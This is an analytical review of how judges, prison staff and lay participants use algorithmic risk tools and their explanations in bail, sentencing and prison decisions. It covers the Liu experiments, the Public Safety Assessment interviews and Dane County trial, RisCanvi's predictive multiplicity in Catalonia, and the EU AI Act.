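The reliance formula shows why people did relatively better on the unfamiliar cases. Joint accuracy is pr + (1 − p)w, where p is the tool's accuracy, r is the share of right predictions people follow and w is the share of wrong ones they reject. The formula can also describe people who never saw the predictions, if we count giving the same answer as following.

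Take the unaided group in the pretrial task. For familiar defendants, p was 0.684 and people's accuracy was 0.609. Liu and colleagues found that people in this task generally agreed with wrong predictions about as often as with right ones, so w can be set to 1 − r. This gives

0.684r + 0.316(1 − r) = 0.609,

and r is about 0.80. In 100 familiar cases, people therefore contradicted about 14 right predictions and 6 wrong ones, and ended up 7.5 points below the tool. To break even, they needed to reject wrong predictions 2.2 times as often as right ones, but they rejected both at the same rate.

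For unfamiliar defendants, the tool's accuracy (p) was 0.550 and people's accuracy was 0.559. People agreed with the tool about 70% of the time, roughly 10 percentage points less than for familiar defendants. These figures imply that r was about 0.73 and w about 0.35. In 100 cases, people contradicted about 15 right predictions and 16 wrong ones. They rejected wrong predictions at 1.3 times the rate they rejected right ones, just above the 1.2 needed to match the accuracy of such a weak tool.

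The number of right predictions that people contradicted hardly changed, but the number of wrong predictions they contradicted more than doubled. Part of the increase came from the tool making 45 mistakes per 100 cases instead of 32, which gave people more mistakes to correct.

Liu and colleagues interpret the lower agreement with wrong predictions as a sign that people can detect the tool's mistakes more accurately when defendants are unfamiliar. But the same pattern appeared in the group that had no help, who could not have detected mistakes in predictions they never saw. Their judgments simply differed more from the tool's for young defendants.

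Seeing the predictions made people more likely to repeat the tool's mistakes. For young defendants in the pretrial data, all three groups with help during the judging phase agreed with wrong predictions significantly more often than the group without help. People who had the interactive version throughout agreed with them most often, although Liu and colleagues had expected that version to make people more critical.

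### How different were the young defendants?

The tool's accuracy fell on young defendants partly because of how Liu and colleagues chose the cases. Across all the pretrial test cases, the gap in accuracy between older and younger defendants was only 2.6 percentage points. The researchers sampled 180 defendants from each group using five random seeds and kept the sample with the widest gap, because they wanted to see whether people would behave differently when the tool did much worse. In that sample, the gap was more than 10 points.

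In samples of this size, the gap varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The largest of five draws will typically be about 6 points above the true value, so chance and selection could turn a gap of 2.6 points into one of 8 or 9. Selection also makes people look better relative to the tool, because the selected samples tend to be ones in which the tool happened to do badly on young defendants.

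Young defendants may also be harder for any model to predict. Age is one of the most useful predictors in these data, but it does little to distinguish between people aged 18 to 25. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people found these cases harder too. Testing a second model trained on defendants of all ages would show how much of the fall came from the missing training data.

Few agencies would build a tool without any data on people under 25, who make up a large share of those arrested. Changes between counties or over several years are likely to be more gradual and harder for a judge to notice. Liu and colleagues suggest that a tool could report how similar a defendant is to the people in its training data. Low similarity would give the judge a reason for caution. A list of contributing facts does not provide this, since it looks the same whether or not the training data included anyone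 like the defendant.

### More useful, but no more accurate

In both recidivism tasks, people who had the interactive version throughout were significantly more likely to call the help useful than people who had the static version throughout. With the COMPAS data, they were also more likely to find the training useful. There was no such difference in the profession task.

Accuracy in the recidivism tasks did not differ significantly between any of the conditions, including the one without help, for either familiar or unfamiliar defendants. The lack of a difference is better evidence here than in Alufaisan and colleagues' study, because the groups were four times as large. But each person judged only 10 cases of each kind, which makes individual results noisy. A comparison of two groups would reliably detect a difference of about four percentage points, but could miss a smaller one.

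In the profession task, the three groups that saw predictions while judging familiar cases were significantly more accurate than the three that did not. The tool was about 20 points more accurate than people on those cases, so people had much more to gain from copying it. The interactive version still had no significant advantage over the static one.

Interactive explanations also took more time. With the pretrial data, the median participant took about 14 minutes with interactive explanations throughout and 8 minutes with static ones. A judge with a few minutes for each case would have trouble finding the extra time.

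Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues watched 15 people use the system and asked them to think aloud. Some hardly touched the controls, while others played with them at length. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." The researchers then added a reminder to use the controls and a video with an example.

These sessions also showed how an explanation can lead people to reject a right prediction. The pretrial model treated a violent charge as a sign that the defendant would keep to the terms of release, and one participant thought it should be the opposite. Liu and colleagues suggest that the pattern may be real, since people facing severe punishment have more reason to behave. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, someone distrusted the tool because it treated extra juvenile charges as a good sign, which may well have been a flaw. A reader who sees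 a strange pattern in an explanation can't easily tell whether it is a mistake or is true but surprising.

### Which facts people relied on

At the end of the recidivism tasks, participants named the three facts that had most influenced their own predictions. Liu and colleagues compared participants who had used the interactive version at any stage with those who had used only the static one. They describe this part of the study as exploratory.

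With the pretrial data, interactive users were more likely to name age and the type of offence, and less likely to name earlier convictions. Earlier convictions, unlike age, were among the three facts most closely correlated with the outcome. With the COMPAS data, interactive users were more likely to name race and sex, and less likely to name the seriousness of the charge. All these differences were statistically significant.

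Liu and colleagues warn that interactive explanations might reinforce human biases. Users could change a defendant's race and see how the prediction responded. The models used race, which the researchers say a deployed tool should not do. Race was also one of the three facts most closely correlated with recorded reoffending in the COMPAS data. Some users may therefore have learned from the tool to rely on race, even if they had no earlier prejudice. Users could not learn this from a model trained without race, though they could still see race in the defendant's description.

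Liu and colleagues also found that, with the pretrial data, people who had the interactive version throughout disagreed with the tool less often than those who had it only in training. When they did disagree, they were wrong more often. This would fit the idea that they overrode the tool for poor reasons, such as a defendant's age, but the difference in how often they were wrong was not statistically significant.

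## Judges and the Public Safety Assessment: interviews and a randomised field trial

The experiments described so far tested people recruited online, who had never decided whether to release a real defendant. Judges know more about crime and can question the people in front of them, so they might make better use of an explanation. Two projects have examined how judges use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor bail tool. In one, researchers showed eight judges explanations of its recommendations and asked them to think aloud. In the other, a Wisconsin county gave judges the PSA report in a random half of bail hearings and withheld it in the rest.

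### Eight judges and one kind of explanation

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, interviewed judges from two US states, all from courts that used the PSA. The judges had served for between 3 and 26.5 years. The researchers based hypothetical cases on 500 real ones from an Iowa county. They included only men charged with non-violent offences and made up the names and other personal details.

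For each case, the judge first saw the facts, the PSA scores and a recommendation, which ranged from A (release without conditions) to F (no release). After deciding, the judge saw a list of counterfactual explanations and could revise the decision, so any revision would show what the explanations added to the recommendation. Sessions lasted about an hour, and judges completed 4.4 cases on average.

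With only nine factors, the researchers could try every possible record. They kept those that differed from the defendant's in one factor and led to a different recommendation. An appendix to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* gives the example of Jay McGrath, an invented man aged 23 or older whom police had arrested for public intoxication. He had missed at least two court dates in the past two years and had an earlier misdemeanour conviction and an earlier sentence to jail or prison. The recommendation was D, release with a face-to-face meeting every two weeks. The explanation gave four changes that would have altered it:

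| Hypothetical change | New recommendation |
|---|---|
| One missed court date in the past two years, not two or more | B: one phone call a month |
| No earlier sentence to jail or prison | C: one meeting a month |
| Aged 21 or 22, not 23 or older | E: electronic monitoring or home detention |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | F: no release |

The size of each step depends on how the PSA assigns points. Missed court dates count towards both the new-arrest score and the missed-court score, so removing a missed date lowers both and moves the recommendation two steps. The earlier sentence counts only towards the new-arrest score, so removing it moves the recommendation one step. The explanation gave these results but did not show how the points produced them.

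### Hypothetical changes taken as real

All eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes to a defendant's record for real ones. One judge, looking at a version of a defendant with one missed court date instead of two, said, "he's only got one failure to appear". When an explanation included a hypothetical pending charge, the same judge wanted to know what the charge was. Lists with changes in both directions were especially confusing, because one defendant's record could not be both shorter and longer.

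The judges had already answered three comprehension questions about the explanations. Every judge got two right on the first attempt, and half needed a second attempt at the remaining one. They could tell what the model would recommend if a fact changed, but when they considered a case, they treated the hypothetical change as real information about the defendant. Yacoby and colleagues point out that this could be dangerous in court, because a judge who detained someone over a hypothetical conviction would probably violate that person's right to due process.

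The judges generally ignored the changes once the interviewers explained that they were hypothetical. One asked the question that became the paper's title. Another said the explanation only left them "more firmly convinced" that their first decision was right.

The researchers had deliberately given the first four judges no advice on how to use the explanations. The other four also received a live presentation, which suggested that if a defendant had a good excuse for a missed court date, the judge could look up what the tool would recommend without counting the missed date. The researchers asked these judges to explain the display back to them, and nearly all explained it well. The extra training made no difference to their decisions.

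### Why a judge might dismiss a counterfactual

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training caused the difficulty. Law students learn to ask whether a victim would still have been hurt if the defendant had acted more carefully, a counterfactual that changes the defendant's conduct in the case. The explanations instead changed the defendant's age or criminal history, both of which were fixed by the time of the arrest. A judge used to the first kind of counterfactual may see no reason to consider a hypothetical defendant with a different age or history.

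This is a hypothesis, since the study did not compare judges with people who lacked legal training. One of the researchers' examples is employment discrimination cases, in which courts ask whether a manager would have made the same decision about someone of a different race or gender. Courts imagine changing a fact about the person to examine the manager's reasoning, much as a counterfactual explanation does with a model. Judges might therefore follow the explanations more easily if the display presented them as evidence about the tool's behaviour, separate from the defendant's record.

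One judge did see two uses for the explanations. If one small change moved the recommendation by several steps, this judge would question the calculation and might change the decision. The explanations could also show which facts to ask about at the hearing. For example, if old missed court dates had raised the recommendation, the lawyers might show that the defendant had since had treatment and become more reliable. The judge could then adjust for those dates, knowing what the tool would recommend without them.

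Yacoby and colleagues suggest letting judges ask about a particular change instead of giving them a long list of changes. Liu and colleagues had tested a similar idea on lay people, who found it more useful but were no more accurate. Judges may have more to gain, because they can learn facts at a hearing that the tool's inputs leave out.

Eight judges are too few to show how common these reactions are. Even if the researchers had chosen them at random, a unanimous result would be compatible with a reaction that only about 63% of judges share, and they actually recruited judges directly and through other judges. They also tested only one display, on judges who were used to the PSA without explanations and had already made a decision before seeing an explanation. The defendants were invented, so no one's freedom was at stake, and there were no outcomes to show whether ignoring the explanations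 made the decisions worse.

### What the judges made of the PSA itself

The interviews also covered how judges use the PSA without explanations. They tended to look at the charge first. One said they never looked at the recommendations when deciding in court, and considered the tool invalid for domestic violence. Another followed very high or very low scores but examined the individual factors when the score was in between. A third usually accepted the recommendation when it was close to their own view, for consistency.

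One judge objected that a young defendant with no criminal history had received a new-arrest score of 2 despite facing only one charge. The PSA gives two points to anyone aged 22 or younger, which is enough for that score. The scoring table is public, but the judge did not seem to know this rule despite working with the tool regularly. Such gaps may be common. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a Virginia survey in which 29% of judges were "very familiar" with the risk tool they used, while 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it.

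Judges may not use a tool the way they say they do. They may play down its influence to protect their independence, or fail to notice it. A field trial can measure that influence directly.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The DMF, or Decision-Making Framework, is the local policy that turns PSA scores into a recommendation. The judge and the lawyers on both sides received the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings after an arrest, and received neither in the other half. The judges were officials called court commissioners.

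Judges mainly chose between a signature bond, which lets people go without paying anything, and cash bail, which they must deposit before release. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of the trial's total, to examine whether judges made fewer mistakes when they had the report.

Judges' mistakes are hard to count because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed an offence if released. Counting only the mistakes among released defendants would be misleading, since a judge who detained nearly everyone would seem to make hardly any. The same problem arises with cash bail, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the defendant had received a signature bond.

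Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. One is a signature bond followed by a new arrest, which appears in the records. The other is cash bail for someone who would not have had a new arrest on a signature bond, which does not. Randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in the second kind without knowing how often it happens. Invented figures show how:

| Per 1,000 hearings | Report withheld | Report given |
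|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 600 | 610 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

Because chance decided which hearings had the report, both groups should contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows that number. But judges with the report gave signature bonds to 10 more of these people, so they must have imposed cash bail on 10 fewer. They also made 20 fewer releases that led to an arrest. Their errors therefore fell by 30 in total, although nobody can tell how many of the 250 or 260 cash bails were unnecessary. In general,

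change in errors = change in releases with a new arrest − change in releases without one.

The method requires that the report affect arrests only through the judge's decision. This would fail if, for instance, a judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behaviour. The method also requires that seeing the report in one case not affect the judge's decision in another. That is less certain, because the same judges worked with and without the report. In Green and Chen's experiment, people seemed to learn from earlier scores how high the risk usually was. If judges did the same, their decisions without the report would also improve, and the trial would underestimate the report's benefit. To make this less likely, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each person's first arrest in the trial, and they cite an earlier check that found no sign of a problem.

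### How far judges followed the PSA

The first row of the table comes from a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, and the others follow from its counts.

| | Report withheld | Report given |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

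Judges made the decision that the PSA recommended about 70% of the time even when they had not seen the report, so high agreement does not prove that the report influenced them. Seeing the report raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. It led judges to impose cash bail more often on people with higher scores and less often on people with lower scores, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed.

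The full trial showed the same pattern. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, the second highest, Griffin and colleagues found that judges gave signature bonds to 45% when they had the report and 58% when they did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

Some of this influence may come from the way officials introduce a tool. Yacoby and colleagues interviewed judges in a different state, one of whom had understood from training that judges should follow the PSA so that researchers could evaluate it. A co-author of the paper who had attended that training remembered a milder message, that an evaluation would be impossible if judges never followed the recommendations.

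### No measurable change in errors

The report did not significantly change the error rate, either overall or for white, non-white, male or female defendants. This was true whether the outcome was a new arrest, a new violent arrest or a missed court date. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no sign that judges with the report had become better at overriding its wrong recommendations.

They call their estimates relatively precise, but the interim sample was too small to detect a small benefit. The report changed about 6% of decisions, assuming nearly all the changes were towards its recommendation. If 60% of those changes were for the better and 40% for the worse, the error rate would fall by only about one percentage point. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the margin of error for the change in error rate at plus or minus seven points. Even if every changed decision had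 gone from wrong to right, the error rate would have fallen by about six points, which the trial could still have missed.

The full trial also found no benefit, using a different measure. Griffin and colleagues compared outcomes for everyone in the two groups, whatever the judge had decided. New arrests occurred in 28% of cases with the report and 27% without it, not a significant difference. Violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

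Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. One is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County, where people with high missed-court scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail itself may have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If the report changed 6% of decisions, and bail mattered for 5% of those people, the report could have affected behaviour in only about 3 of every 1,000 cases. Explaining the score better would not solve either problem.

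This also exposes a weakness in how the 2025 analysis defines an error. It counts a signature bond as a mistake whenever a new arrest follows, even if cash bail would not have prevented the arrest. The trial's first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), instead distinguished people whose misconduct a stricter decision would prevent from those who would behave the same way under either decision. That distinction is closer to what a court needs to know, but it requires stronger assumptions because nobody can observe the same person under both decisions.

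### Judges compared with the PSA alone

Since the PSA's recommendation is available for every case, Ben-Michael and colleagues could also estimate what would have happened if judges had always followed it. They could give only a range, because some outcomes are missing.

In 20.7% of the hearings without a report, the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge granted a signature bond. The records show whether these people were arrested again. If 70% of them were not, following the PSA would have added unnecessary cash bail in 14.5% of hearings. In another 9.4% of hearings, the judge imposed cash bail against the PSA's recommendation. Nobody knows how many of those decisions were unnecessary, so following the PSA could have avoided anywhere from 0 to 9.4 percentage points of unnecessary cash bail. The net increase would therefore be between 5.1 and 14.5 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues use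 a more refined version of this reasoning that can narrow the range.

Based on the trial data, the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than judges did, without clearly reducing the number of people who had a new arrest after a signature bond. Its total error rate for non-white defendants was significantly higher than the judges' rate. For defendants as a whole, judges were clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. At lower ratios, the results were inconclusive. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

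This does not necessarily mean that judges predicted behaviour better than the PSA's scores. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and judges imposed it in about 25%. The recommendation depends on local policy as well as on the scores, so a more lenient policy could have led to fewer unnecessary cash bails with the same scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried Llama 3, a language model now well out of date, on the same facts. It too was harsher than the judges and made more errors.

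They also looked for cases where the report would help judges. The best rule they found was to provide it only for people with a violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. They estimated that this would reduce the error rate by only one percentage point compared with never providing the report.

### A readable score, with no added explanation

The Dane County trial compared bail decisions made with a score that anyone can recompute from a published table to decisions made without a score. It showed that adopting a readable tool is not enough to noticeably improve bail decisions. No judge received an unexplained score, so the trial did not test the effect of adding an explanation. Its results don't show that explanations fail, or that a secret score would have done as well.

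A court could use the same method to test an explanation by randomly adding one to half of the PSA reports. But the effect would probably be small, and with the variation seen in Dane County, a trial would need roughly 95,000 hearings per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point fall in the error rate. A more practical first test might measure whether the explanation changed which recommendations judges overrode.

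### Who overrides well

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied how accurate judges are when they override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm in these cases, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The other 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm when they overrode it. Angelova and her co-authors found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They were also less likely to overreact to striking events.

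This result does not necessarily contradict the Dane County trial, where judges did better than the PSA alone, because the two studies covered different courts and addressed different questions. The Dane County comparison included the effect of a strict local bail policy, while Angelova and her co-authors focused on the judges' overrides. A court-wide average can also obscure large differences between judges.

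Judges may also depart from a recommendation because they care about something other than the predicted risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the use of risk scores in sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. According to the abstract of an earlier version, people convicted of felonies received longer sentences if their scores were high and shorter ones if they were low. However, judges systematically showed leniency to young defendants despite their high risk, and seemed to use the scores less over time. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

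The abstract of Stevenson's talk in *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021) reports no net reduction in incarceration, although the scores were meant to reduce the prison population. It also reports racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges applied them.

A recommendation can also change the consequences of a decision for the judge. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, separately from the effect of the prediction. One possible reason is that following a recommendation gives a judge some protection from blame if the person reoffends. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that, just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely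 to follow recommendations to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed.

### What an explanation could do for overrides

An explanation is most likely to help a judge who has relevant information that the tool lacks, such as a defendant's good excuse for missing a court date. One of the eight interviewed judges suggested a similar use. This benefit depends on what the judge learns at the hearing, which may be why it was hard to detect in experiments that gave people and models nearly the same facts.

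The same list of reasons could make other overrides worse. A judge who tends to overreact to striking events might see a violent conviction on the list and give it more weight. Telling the judge that the score already includes the conviction might prevent this, but Green and Chen's participants had that kind of information and still departed from the tool in ways less favourable to Black defendants.

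If judges weigh more than the risk of rearrest, an explanation could increase overrides and lower measured accuracy without making decisions worse. A Virginia judge who thinks youth calls for mercy would have reason to set aside a score after learning that the defendant's age had raised it. An experiment that measured accuracy by later arrests would often count that choice as an error. To interpret such a result, researchers would need to ask judges why they departed from the tool, and separate disagreements about risk from those about what the defendant deserves.

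Explanations are less useful when judges follow a recommendation to avoid blame or win an election, because these judges may already know that the prediction is doubtful. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that there is little evidence about when overrides help. If courts recorded the reason for each override, they could begin to gather that evidence and learn which judges have information worth adding to the score.

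## RisCanvi in Catalonia: prison professionals, conflicting models and European law

Prisons in Catalonia, an autonomous region of Spain, have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Teams of prison staff can override its risk score before the score reaches a judge. Researchers have tested a version of RisCanvi with the professionals who use it, and have searched for other formulas that predict about equally well. RisCanvi also falls under the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

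### Who fills it in and what it informs

Psychologists, social workers and other staff answer 43 questions about each prisoner, using records and interviews. Of these, 20 cover static factors, such as age at first offence, and 23 cover dynamic factors that can change in prison, such as education, drug abuse and plans for the future (Singh and Castillo, 2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*). Software uses the answers to rate the prisoner's risk as low, medium or high.

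According to *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), RisCanvi predicts violent reoffending, violence inside prison, self-injury and breaches of prison leave. It also predicts return to prison for any new crime, the outcome Singh and Castillo studied.

A team then makes its own assessment, which informs decisions about the person's parole, level of confinement and rehabilitation programme. A new evaluation is due every six months, but the gaps are often longer.

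Portela and colleagues describe RisCanvi's weights as whole numbers that experts chose by hand, while Singh and Castillo describe a logistic regression. The Justice Department may have changed the formula between the two descriptions. Prisoners and the staff who assess them usually cannot see the weights.

### The experiment with crowdworkers and professionals

Portela and colleagues tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi's score for violent reoffending. They fitted a logistic regression to the records of 597 released prisoners, using the 23 items in the original score plus age, gender and nationality. The model's AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the original score.

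Between December 2020 and July 2021, 609 people took part. They were 541 crowdworkers living in Catalonia, 25 data science students and practitioners, 4 criminology students, and 39 professionals recruited through the Justice Department.

Each participant judged 11 cases, three of which ended in a return to prison. To protect privacy, the researchers made each case by mixing the records of similar prisoners. Participants read the 23 items and estimated the risk, then saw the tool's estimate beside their own, which they could revise. Control groups of crowdworkers gave a single estimate without ever seeing the tool's.

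In the first round, the tool had an AUC of only 0.61 on the chosen cases, so the researchers replaced two of them, which raised the AUC to 0.75. The table gives AUCs for the later groups, before and after they saw the tool's estimate. Some participants saw risk as a percentage, and others as a score from 0 to 10 relative to other prisoners.

| Group | Control | Percentage: before, after | Relative score: before, after |
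|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, round 2 (146) | 0.65 | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Crowdworkers, round 3 (148) | 0.65 | 0.59, 0.67 | 0.64, 0.66 |
| Data science students (14) | – | 0.65, 0.69 | 0.59, 0.67 |
| Data science practitioners (11) | – | 0.74, 0.73 | 0.67, 0.72 |
| Prison professionals, first group (25) | – | 0.64, 0.77 | 0.64, 0.67 |
| Prison professionals, second group (14) | – | 0.55, 0.70 | 0.56, 0.59 |

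Almost every group ranked the cases better after seeing the tool's estimate. But crowdworkers who expected to see it started out worse than the control group, who worked without it. In round 2, those who saw percentages improved by about 0.08 but finished only about 0.01 above the control group. Portela and colleagues suggest that participants put less effort into a first answer when they know they can revise it. The control group had only 17 people, so its average is uncertain, but a before-and-after comparison could exaggerate the tool's benefit several times over. No professionals worked without the tool, so their gains could be exaggerated too.

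Professionals in the first group who saw percentages finished at 0.77, slightly above the tool's 0.75. This is thin evidence of complementary performance, because three people who returned to prison and eight who did not make only 24 pairs to rank, so a difference of 0.02 is about half a pair per participant.

The researchers conclude that people with relevant training predict better than crowdworkers. The first group of professionals finished higher, but it started at 0.64, no better than the crowdworkers in the control group, and the second group started even lower. Part of the professionals' advantage may have come from using the score more. In the main targeted study, people with a background in criminology or prison work revised 37% of their estimates, compared with 26% for crowdworkers and 13% for data scientists.

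### What participants saw with the score

In most groups, the second screen showed the tool's estimate as a number and a risk category, with no reasons. Participants named the three items that mattered most to their own estimate, but they could not see which items influenced the tool's estimate. The study therefore mainly tests the effect of the score itself.

One group in the first round may have seen an explanation. In the main text, Portela and colleagues write that 100 crowdworkers saw only the risk category and another 99 saw the category and a number. In the appendix, they add that these 99 also saw the most important features behind the tool's prediction. Their final AUC was 0.61, compared with 0.62 for the group that saw only the category. Even if the appendix is right, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the number and the features appeared together.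 Following the tool would also have helped little on those cases.

### What professionals said about the items

The researchers then held focus groups with 13 participants, including six Justice Department staff, most of them psychologists. The staff did not want a fully automated system, but they valued a score for training new colleagues and for double-checking difficult cases. The psychologists worried that judges might set aside a professional's report in favour of the score.

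Staff also described how they fill in the items, which matters for explaining the result. They found the allowed answers of yes, maybe or no too crude. They said they sometimes "compensate" for a high answer on one item with a low answer on another, so that the final score matches what they think is right for the person. One added that some colleagues answer more punitively than others.

A feature list based on such answers could be fully faithful to the model and still mislead readers. For example, it might show that hostility raised a prisoner's score when a staff member had marked him as hostile partly to reach that score.

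### How equally accurate formulas disagree

Many formulas can predict about equally well from the same records but disagree about individual prisoners, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose one formula adds 3 points for a drug problem and 1 for having no plans after release, another reverses those weights, and both predict a return to prison at 2 points or more. They agree about anyone with both problems or neither. But if ten prisoners have only a drug problem, ten have only a lack of plans, and half of each group return to prison, then each formula is right about 10 of the 20, although the two disagree about all 20.

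Singh and Castillo measured it with records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019. They counted people as reoffenders if they went back to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. They worked with Justice Department researchers to turn the legal rules into a program that could apply this definition to the records. They tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended.

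They looked for points formulas with whole-number weights. They first found the most accurate ones they could. Then they searched for others whose error was within one percentage point of those and whose error rates differed as little as possible between age, sex and nationality groups. Ten searches from different starting points produced 78 formulas.

Two formulas drawn at random from the 78 gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time. All 78 agreed for nearly 70% of people. For the other 30% or so, about 560 people, the prediction depended on which formula the prison chose. These figures imply that two random formulas disagreed about someone in this group roughly 30% of the time (0.09/0.30), as they would if 64 formulas made one prediction and 14 made the other.

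Equally accurate formulas could disagree much more than these did. If r of K formulas are wrong about someone, then r(K − r) pairs of formulas disagree about that person. Total disagreement is highest when mistakes are spread evenly across people. With 78 formulas that are each wrong about 30% of people, average agreement could be as low as 57%. These formulas were mostly wrong about the same people, and disagreed mainly about those whose scores were near the threshold.

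The true share of people affected is probably higher than 30%, because the search missed some formulas that would have qualified, and including them could only raise the total. Singh and Castillo also used yes-or-no predictions, whereas RisCanvi's three levels have two thresholds, which leaves more room for borderline cases.

### Making progress count

A formula fitted to past data can produce a higher risk score when a prisoner improves. In the regression that Portela and colleagues built, alcohol dependence has a weight of −0.89, which multiplies the odds of violent reoffending by about 0.41. Before a final calibration step, a prisoner with alcohol dependence and a predicted risk of 29% would have a predicted risk of 50% after successful treatment, if nothing else changed. In RisCanvi's hand-set formula, the same item has a weight of +3.

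Singh and Castillo prevent such reversals by coding every item so that a higher value means a worse answer, and allowing only weights of zero or more. Improving on an item can then never raise a prisoner's score. They write that this ensures progress lowers the score, but improving on an item with a weight of zero leaves it unchanged. As they acknowledge, the rule also gives no protection if, between two evaluations, the prison adopts a new formula that gives less weight to whatever the prisoner has improved.

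### The lowest-risk policy

Singh and Castillo propose settling disagreements between formulas by giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 produces. If even one formula predicts no reoffending, that becomes the prediction. They base this on the legal principle of deciding doubtful cases in the defendant's favour. They also compare it to a built-in appeal, because a prisoner would not have to find the more lenient formula and argue for it. The rule about progress still holds, since the lowest score can't rise if none of the 78 scores does.

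| People released in 2019 | Accuracy | False positive rate | Share of reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Single formulas from the first search | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest-risk policy | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Compared with the single formulas, the policy would have wrongly predicted reoffending for about 200 fewer people, but missed about 77 more who did reoffend. Singh and Castillo give two reasons for its success. Most people do not reoffend, so favouring the lower risk corrects more mistakes than it causes. The training data also contained too many reoffenders, because nobody counts as a non-reoffender until five years have passed. If these reasons are correct, a single formula with a higher threshold might achieve part of the same gain.

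The lowest-risk policy is lenient only compared with the other new formulas. RisCanvi predicted reoffending for so few people that it was about as accurate as a rule that predicted nobody would reoffend. Replacing RisCanvi with the lowest-risk policy would have flagged about 290 more people who reoffended and about 300 more who did not.

The 78 formulas can also award points on different scales, so a low score on one may not mean the same as a low score on another. This does not affect a yes-or-no prediction, but staff would need a common scale to assign low, medium and high levels.

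### Reasons that depend on the choice of formula

Thackshanaramana's comparison showed that models can make the same predictions for different reasons. The same could happen in Catalonia, because the weights of both static and dynamic items varied considerably across the 78 formulas.

Both of the invented formulas give 4 points to a prisoner who has a drug problem and no plans for after release, and both predict that he will return to prison. The first gives 3 of those points for drugs, while the second gives 3 for the lack of plans. Each explanation is exact because it lists the formula's own points, so a better explanation method would not remove the conflict. A prisoner who saw only the first explanation would reasonably conclude that drug treatment was the best way to lower his score.

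Singh and Castillo did not compare explanations person by person, so it is unclear how often the main reason would change. The lowest-risk policy could make such conflicts visible because it may use different formulas for different people. Two cellmates might find that the same drug problem added 3 points to one's risk score and 1 to the other's. Staff could reduce the problem by checking which items count heavily in nearly all the formulas and presenting only those as firm reasons.

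### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, treats the assessment of reoffending risk by law enforcement authorities as a high-risk use of AI. Under the Act, these authorities include bodies that carry out criminal penalties, such as prison services.

Article 5 bans the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit an offence. Profiling means the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, which fairly describes how software produces a RisCanvi score. RisCanvi probably remains lawful because staff make their own assessment and because a court has already convicted the people they assess. The first defence would weaken if staff routinely adopted the score without further thought.

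Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, watch for over-reliance on it and override it. An unexplained score is harder to interpret, but the Act does not prescribe SHAP, counterfactuals or any other explanation method.

Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a listed high-risk system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

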